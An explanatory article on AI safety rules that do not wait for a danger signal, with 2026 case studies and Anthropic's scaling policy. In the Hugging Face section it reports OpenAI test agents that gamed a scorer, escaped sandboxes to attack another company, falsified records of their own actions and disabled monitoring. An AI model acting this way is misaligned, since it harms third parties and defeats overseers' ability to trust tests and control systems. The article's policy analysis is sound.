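# AI safety rules that work without waiting for a detected danger signal

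## What it means for a rule not to wait for a danger signal

Many AI safety rules restrict a system only after someone observes a danger signal, which is any observation that people take as evidence of danger, such as an incident, a failed test, or a capability that crosses a stated threshold. A signal becomes a trigger when lawmakers or companies make it the condition for restrictions. A rule without a trigger imposes its duties from the start, or on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has observed danger. Rules of this kind have governed medicines and nuclear reactors for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed similar ones for frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which many laws define by the amount of computation used to train them.

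Suppose a company has a new frontier model ready for release. In an incident-driven regime, where restrictions come only after people have noticed a harm and identified its cause, the company releases the model at once. Three months later, a hospital loses its patient records in a cyberattack, investigators find that the attackers used the model, and the regulator orders the company to restrict it. If the law instead requires proof of safety before release, the company holds the model back for those three months while it gathers evidence that the risk of such attacks is acceptably low. The delay protects the hospital's records if the model was dangerous, but if it was safe, everyone who would have used it loses three months of use, and no investigator will report that loss.

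A rule produces a false positive when it blocks, delays or burdens a safe system, and a false negative when it lets a dangerous system through or catches it too late. Waiting for incidents keeps false positives rare but leads to more false negatives, while requiring proof of safety does the reverse. The choice between them therefore depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

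### Four designs

Rules without a trigger come in four main designs. They differ most clearly in what happens when nobody observes anything at all.

Under an affirmative safety burden, the developer must show that risk is acceptably low, and the regulator need not show that it is high. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) apply this burden to AI in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator sets a ceiling for each category of risk, and the developer presents evidence that its activities stay below it. The evidence comes from the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency planning. Their ceilings, which they offer only as illustrations, run from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared to 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. A developer that has observed nothing has no evidence to present and so cannot proceed. *Taking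 control* (2023) goes further and proposes to prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. It concedes that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. Taken literally, the proposal would therefore be a moratorium on that development until the science improves.

Licensing by default makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. It usually comes with an affirmative safety burden, but either can exist alone. An agency could grant every license unless its own staff found a danger, which would leave the burden of proof on the agency. A law could also require developers to hold evidence of safety without requiring them to get permission before release. Under licensing, a model stays unreleased until the agency acts, so a slow or understaffed agency delays safe and dangerous models alike.

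A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a permit on a set date unless someone renews it. Scheduled reauthorization sets the date by which a legislature or regulator must decide again. Without renewal, a developer must stop the activity its permit allowed, but it no longer has to meet any safety obligations that have expired.

Time-based review, meaning reassessment at fixed intervals, is the mildest of the four. People examine the system on the scheduled date even if nothing has gone wrong, but if they find no problem, everything continues as before. Event-based review, by contrast, happens only after a specified event, such as an accident or a new model.

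A rule that requires testing before release still waits for a danger signal if developers may release a model whenever the tests find nothing. Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard if they observe a stated capability or risk. Their staff test models in advance, but they go ahead with a model if the tests show nothing alarming. *Taking control* objects that such frameworks reverse the burden of proof, because they let developers keep scaling up until risks have already appeared. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* makes the same complaint about outside evaluations, where everyone assumes safety if the evaluators fail to find danger.

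### Why a signal may come too late

Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to report. If a model slightly worsens the financial advice that ten million people receive, the total loss may be large even though no one loses enough to complain or even notice. People who do notice a harm may not know what caused it. A fraud victim, for example, seldom knows which model wrote the message. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that damage may be hard both to quantify and to link to a specific model or developer.

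Tests can give a danger signal before any harm occurs, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that models can sometimes recognize a test. *Shifting the burden of proof* adds that dangerous properties may emerge suddenly, and that outside auditors have less money, expertise and access than the developers they examine. The essay acknowledges that progress may be gradual and failures easy to spot, but argues that nobody should risk very large harms by relying on this.

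The company best placed to find a danger may also have a reason not to look. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides limited resources between making a product work and investigating whether it does harm, while the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If the regulator leaves products alone when their harm is unknown and imposes fines once it is known, evidence of harm brings the firm only fines, so it doesn't investigate. In this model, waiting for evidence of harm therefore reduces how much evidence is produced. Letting the regulator ban products without proof of harm can restore some of the incentive, because the firm may investigate to avoid an unnecessary ban, but only if the fines would still leave it some profit.

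The remaining difficulty is that the first clear event may be the catastrophe itself. Minor car crashes and software faults happen often, so regulators can learn from them. Engineered pandemics don't provide a similar series of minor events, so a rule triggered by the first one would take effect too late, even if it worked as designed. This objection is much more serious than the others because when harm is diffuse or hard to trace but still reversible, an incident-driven regime loses time and money by acting on a late signal but can recover.

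### Regulation in advance and liability afterwards

Economists studied a close relative of this choice long before AI companies faced it: whether to control accidents by regulating safety in advance or by making injurers pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk;
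- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm they might do;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- how much each system costs to administer.

Liability can fail when a party cannot pay for all the harm it causes or might not be sued. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a party that might cause harm *h*, holds assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q* takes care as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*). A hypothetical company with $20 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would therefore treat a possible $100 billion disaster as a $10 billion one. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, reports strong evidence of this effect in environmental cases. It discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy, because premiums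 make the company pay for the expected loss in advance.

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how much risk each party creates, so it sets one standard suited to the average party, which requires too much care from safer parties and too little from more dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability when assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or when the parties pose similar enough risks. Between these extremes, the best policy uses both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability leads the riskier parties to take more care than the standard requires.

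The best argument for incident-driven rules is that they cost less to administer. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) imagines restaurants that can each install sprinklers for $2,000, which cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant, and a regulator who inspects them all spends that on every one. Under a negligence rule, the threat of paying damages is enough to get the sprinklers installed, so only 1% of restaurants have fires. A court that checks only after a fire therefore spends an average of $5 per restaurant. The result assumes that restaurants can pay for the fire and that victims can prove what caused it. Shavell notes that if either assumption fails, the harm can outweigh the saving.

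Shavell's first consideration, knowledge, is harder to apply to AI. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which would ordinarily favor liability, since it lets the better-informed party choose its own precautions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case, which argued that where damage may be irreversible, the party causing the threat should bear the burden of proof because it holds the information. The two positions are compatible because Shavell's regulator sets a uniform standard without that information, whereas requiring developers to show that their models are safe gives them a reason to share what they know.

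Developers' beliefs about risk matter as well as their knowledge. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers expect less harm than society does, and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. Charging developers for the actual damage works perfectly when both sides agree on the odds. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one that thinks harm is impossible ignores the charge. Under the model's best policy, the regulator permits immediate release when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, it requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues add that liability performs well where developers are much better informed, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages. Their model therefore supports requiring approval before full release only when uncertainty is high.

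### The precautionary principle and its critics

The best-known general argument for acting without proof of danger is the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) distinguishes three strengths of it. Under the weak form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This form does not specify who must prove what. The strong form, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not mention cost. A still stronger version forbids the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto reads this as a demand for complete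 certainty. An affirmative safety burden puts the burden of proof on the proposer, as the strong form does, but it need not demand certainty. For example, it can set a strict but nonzero ceiling of 1 in 100,000.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky steps without proof of safety forbids all of them. Holding back an AI model also creates risk, because users might have found a treatment or a dangerous software flaw with it during the months of delay. A US National Academies chapter on hazardous substances makes a similar point, that erring on the side of safety protects people only if removing a suspected hazard has no large opportunity cost and creates no serious new risk.

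Kaivanto replies that the risks of precaution should be counted along with everything else. A hazard created by the restriction itself makes restricting harder to justify, but it does not settle the matter in advance. Sunstein accepts part of this. His shorter article, *Paralyzing Principle*, grants that it makes sense to spend resources to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and compares the principle to a kind of insurance. His objection defeats precaution as an absolute rule, but not a precautionary rule defended by weighing the harms of restricting against the harms of not restricting. Figueroa and colleagues cite the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners as one that removed a product despite limited later evidence of harm, and the US ban on thalidomide and the phase-out of ozone-destroying CFCs as bans that averted severe harm.

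### Comparing the costs of error

Other fields have made this comparison explicit. Easterbrook (2005) sets out the version in antitrust law, where courts make mistakes in both directions and the rules should reflect what each mistake costs. For an AI release, five quantities are enough for a first comparison:

- *p*, the chance that a release is dangerous;
- *g*, the share of dangerous releases that a gate before release stops;
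- *s*, the share that a trigger stops in time;
- *L*, the loss from a dangerous release;
- *D*, the cost of delaying a safe one.

With a gate, the expected cost of a release is *p*(1 − *g*)*L* for the dangers that get through, plus (1 − *p*)*D* for the delay of safe systems. With a trigger it is *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, if the trigger never raises a false alarm. The gate is therefore better when

*p*(*g* − *s*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

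In an invented example, a gate stops half of dangerous releases (*g* = 0.5) and a trigger stops a fifth in time (*s* = 0.2). A dangerous release costs $100 billion, and delaying a safe one costs $100 million. The gate then prevents $30 billion more loss per dangerous release than the trigger does, which is 300 times the cost of one delay. The two therefore have the same expected cost when *p*, the share of releases that are dangerous, is about 1 in 300. If 1 release in 100 is dangerous, the expected cost per release is $599 million with the gate and $800 million with the trigger. If only 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it is about $150 million with the gate and $80 million with the trigger.

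If Sunstein is right that delay has serious dangers of its own, *D* is higher than assumed. At a *D* of $10 billion, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 4.

The result is also very sensitive to *s*. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Share the trigger stops in time (*s*) | Chance of danger at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 500 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 300 |
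| 0.4 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.45 | about 1 in 50 |
| 0.49 | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.5 or more | never |

If a trigger catches as much as the gate, the gate only adds delay, however large *L* is. People who disagree about gates for AI may therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about whether warnings would come first. A high *g* is not guaranteed either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, so rules that operate afterwards deserve more attention.

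The formula treats a gate and a trigger as alternatives, but a regulator can use both. If they fail independently, together they stop *g* + (1 − *g*)*s* of dangerous releases, or 60% with the figures above. Adding a gate to an existing trigger would then be worthwhile once about 1 in 400 releases is dangerous. Assuming independence is generous, since a flaw that examiners miss may also produce no early incidents. The formula also applies to systems already in use, with *g* as the share of dangerous ones that a scheduled review catches and *D* as the cost of reviewing or interrupting a safe one. More review is not always better, however. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects become clear only after they begin and which are costly to undo, and identify conditions in which a regulator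 should commit to not reopening its decision.

Kaivanto reaches a similar comparison through signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions from noisy evidence. He divides the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the innovation when this ratio is very low, allow it when the ratio is very high, and wait and monitor in between. The width of that middle range depends on how well current science can tell harmful products from harmless ones. If science cannot tell them apart at all, waiting for a signal is not worthwhile because the signal would carry no information. The middle range then disappears, and the regulator should block the innovation if the ratio is below 1 and allow it if the ratio is above 1.

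The case for delay also depends on how people learn about a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about those risks over time. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with a model in which people learn from using the technology, where faster release can be better as long as it is reversible. A developer can reverse the release of an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded.

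For frontier AI, nobody can yet measure *p*, *g*, *s* or *L*. A dangerous model that happens to do no harm looks like a safe one, which hides *p*. Measuring *g* would require running a gate and then finding out how many of the models that passed were dangerous. Incident records include only the signals that arrived, so *s* can't be calculated from them, and no one has observed the kind of catastrophe that would fix the upper range of *L*. *D* is the easiest of the five to estimate, because a company can estimate its lost revenue and economists can estimate some of what users lose. But Kaivanto thinks a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to credibly identify the loss from wrongly blocking it or wrongly letting it through.

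## Incident-driven rules in practice: OpenAI's 2026 agent break-in and driverless cars

Nobody can yet calculate what share of dangerous AI systems a trigger would stop in time, but two events in 2026 show how quickly people respond to a clear warning. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and most of the responses over the next five months were voluntary. In November, three driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later, California barred their operator from all freeways in the state.

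### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents. It ran each one in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. But the agents shared an unauthorized message board, where they helped each other cheat on the test. Many then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

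The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarized the findings under the same title. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. California later said the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing services.

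OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). METR and OpenAI published separate reports on August 26. In its report, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

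Less than a month later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

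Governments moved more slowly. On September 29, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, the White House announced deadlines for some of them (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

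California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, and he wants a court to order changes. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

| Response to the break-in | Date | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Who can enforce it |
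|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some reinforcement learning | August 18 | 28 | OpenAI |
| METR's and OpenAI's reports | August 26 | 36 | nobody |
| White House accord | September 29 | 70 | nobody |
| California's subpoena | September 30 | 71 | a court |
| California's lawsuit | November 16 | 118 | a court, if the state wins |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | due December 31 | 163 | nobody |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | due January 31, 2027 | 194 | nobody |

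The accord is only partly a response to the break-in, since it covers much more. Its deadlines resemble a rule without a trigger because they fall due whether or not there is another incident, but they are promises that companies are not legally required to keep.

Even if California wins, OpenAI might pay little in penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count far more violations, and the state also wants any profits from them. But the basic penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the court orders would matter more.

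### What if nobody had noticed?

The break-in was close to an ideal warning. The victim was a technology company that could investigate an intrusion, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the damage was small enough to repair. Even so, almost four months passed before it led to a lawsuit, and the faster responses depended on OpenAI's willingness to act.

The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas investigators of a US plane crash have a legal right to the evidence. OpenAI gave METR's team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and the three investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions a regulator would most want answered, including whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion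 had gone and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI has since said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May, about two months before the attack. If the attack had gone unnoticed as well, none of the responses in the table would have followed, and the agents could have kept whatever access they had gained. OpenAI might also have trusted test results that its agents got by cheating. That would have undermined its if-then commitments, which rely on tests to reveal dangerous capabilities.

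The agents did try to hide their cheating, sometimes by falsifying records of their own actions. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and he saw no case in which they altered the original transcripts. But Boone reports that OpenAI later disclosed, in October, that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month after that, OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, triggers will catch a smaller share of dangers in time as the possible harm grows.

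Outsiders also see only some of the warnings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of its 80 or more incidents. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

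However, requiring permission before release would not have prevented the break-in. The agents attacked during testing, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI was using internally. To address this danger, a rule that doesn't wait for a danger signal would have to apply to testing, for example by requiring the developer to show in advance that its sandboxes can contain the agents.

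### Driverless cars

Incident-driven rules have a much better record with cars. Under a 1966 US law, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the affected vehicles and repair them for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well a computer drives. A company can therefore put a driverless car that meets the standards on the road without first showing any federal official that it drives safely.

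California also requires companies to get permits before they put driverless cars on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver on board, another for testing without one, and a third for offering the cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission must separately authorize paid rides.

These permits are why the DMV could ban Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, from freeways so quickly. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a second freeway. The DMV imposed the ban on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Earlier corrective measures had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones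 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo says the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

The DMV issued a binding order within a week of a near miss. It could do so because Waymo already needed its permission to operate. California had no comparable permit to restrict when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its attorney general had to build a case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Some US bills on frontier AI would give officials emergency powers closer to the DMV's.

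Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. By November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on a single day under the federal recall system, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall of driverless cars is often a software update, which can correct a fault across the whole fleet. Until that update, every car may have the same fault because the cars share software.

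### Why crashes make good triggers

Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers overall. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Under its published method, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. It estimates the human rate from police records and mileage data for the areas where its cars operate, and adjusts for unreported injuries. Crashes count regardless of who caused them.

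Waymo's researchers chose this benchmark, and the company gains if the public believes the result. The comparison is with the average driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it does not show that Waymo is 82% safer than a sober person in a new car. Still, the benchmark would have to overstate human injury crashes more than fivefold for the difference to disappear. The figure is weaker evidence about freeways, because most of the miles were on city streets and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

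This comparison is possible because injury crashes are common. Human drivers would have hundreds of them over 270 million miles, so a large difference is very unlikely to be luck. Deaths are too rare for the same method. US drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three per 270 million, so a fleet that was no safer would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of having none over that distance. Regulators who relied only on fatal crashes would need a far longer record, and they would have no useful record for an event expected once a century.

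Crashes also have a known time and place, and the vehicle records what it did. Each one harms only a few people, so regulators can learn from several crashes before they act. If they act too late, they can still take the cars off the road. An AI model that gives some users bad medical advice might suit incident-driven rules for similar reasons, provided someone links the injuries to the advice.

Even with cars, the regulator needs honest reports. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it said the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. Unlike a crash on a public street, an incident inside an AI company's test environment may have no witnesses outside the company.

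### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

If regulators had demanded near-perfect driving before allowing driverless cars on the road, the delay might have led to many more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the research organization RAND compared a policy that allows driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They projected road deaths under each policy across hundreds of possible futures that differed in how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve.

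The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly every future examined in the short term. In the long term it saved more in all of them, and in many the difference exceeded half a million lives. Early cars save some lives immediately, and their experience on the road helps later cars improve sooner.

A simplified example shows when waiting would be better. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year on some set of roads, and driverless cars could replace all of them. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year. If officials wait 15 years for cars that are 90% safer, they lose the 15,000 lives that the early cars would have saved, even if those cars never improved. The better cars would then save 8,000 more lives a year than the early ones. Early release is therefore worse only if it delays the better cars by almost two years or more, for example because a bad crash turns the public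 against the technology.

In terms of the earlier formula, *D*, the loss from delaying a safe system, includes lives as well as revenue. But *L*, the loss from a dangerous release, stays limited because Kalra and Groves model ordinary road deaths rather than a single fault or cyberattack that makes an entire fleet crash at once. Their result also assumes that the first driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which someone has to establish beforehand. It is therefore an argument against requiring a very high standard of proof, but not against having a standard. The argument applies best to frontier AI models that could save many lives and whose failures would be small and easy to see.

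### How much evidence should lawmakers need?

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, and said that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, took a similar position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that policies that are hard to reverse should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. The reasoning is that rules written before anyone understands a risk may burden developers without reducing the risk.

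Newsom then asked for expert advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on particular bills. It does not recommend waiting for harm, and it counts simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. But it asks policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. To improve the evidence, it recommends more public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

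The break-in offers some support for this broad view of evidence. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as unclear but growing. They also noted that recent models exploited loopholes in their objectives, which was harmless so far but might foreshadow later harm. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to cheat on a test. Lawmakers who counted only observed harm would have had much less warning.

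Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from gathering it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so employees have a reason not to create records unless they are required to. Figueroa and colleagues similarly found that a firm may avoid investigating harm if evidence would bring it only fines.

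A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history shows that an industry can exploit an undefined standard of proof, though it does not show that people who ask for evidence about AI are acting in bad faith.

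Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a sufficient one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing understanding and impose little burden if the risk turns out to be small. They list 15 goals for regulators, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

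Supporters of these rules may underestimate the work involved. Outside assessments take time and skilled people, and a register is of little use if no official can interpret it or act on it. But mandatory incident reports could fix problems like the alleged gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and the 27 it disclosed, without delaying releases.

Both sides want outside evaluation, more disclosure and incident reporting, and lawmakers can require all three without waiting for a danger signal. The sides differ more over rules that block a system until its developer shows that it is safe. Such rules force developers to produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues want, but they also impose heavy restrictions, which according to the 2024 article require a high standard of proof.

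Lawmakers could instead write the restrictions in advance and apply them only when a stated capability appears. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, defended such if-then commitments as a form of evidence-based policy during the debate over SB 1047. It warned that lawmakers may be too late if they wait for a dangerous capability and then need another 24 months to pass a law. Writing the law early removes that delay, but someone must still detect the capability, and OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test designed to measure such a capability.

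## AI companies' safety frameworks: capability triggers and scheduled reviews

AI companies wrote if-then commitments for themselves before any legislature did. In September 2023, Anthropic was the first to publish a policy that tied particular safeguards to particular capabilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. But in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced much of the original promise with regular public reports on risk.

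### A tripwire for weapons advice

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and few of them want to, so a model that offered this expertise to anyone could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 were not close to having this ability.

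He calls the dangerous capability a tripwire. A model has it if its advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from getting this advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests suggested that the tripwire was near.

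Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help and be compared with a group working without it. Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task with similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps novices most need help with. The most common substitute is just a set of questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding an attack, so a model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that does well may or may not have it. Once models do well on the questions, only the slow and expensive tests can show whether they have the capability.

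The commitment costs little if models never become dangerous, because the developer then pays only for the tests. Karnofsky hoped this would make it acceptable both to people who expected the danger soon and to people who doubted it would ever come.

He also conceded that testers can never fully rule out a capability, because better prompts or new tools may bring it out later, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a less careful rival came close to building more capable models. In the long run he wanted regulation, which he thought might begin about two years later, once companies had learned which practices worked.

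### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required staff to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It also required tests every three months, because further training and new tools can make an existing model more capable. If a model reached the next "AI Safety Level", Anthropic had to apply that level's safeguards or pause. The tests were supposed to give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in compute short of dangerous capabilities.

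Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year in its public record of changes. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because their methods could not predict it with confidence. The company judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the tests.

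Two small revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In May, it narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this revision minor and needed no regulator's approval to make it, but the change made the level 3 safeguards easier to meet in the same month that the company activated them.

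Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, once a model could automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus did much of the work the threshold was meant to trigger without first establishing that a model had crossed it.

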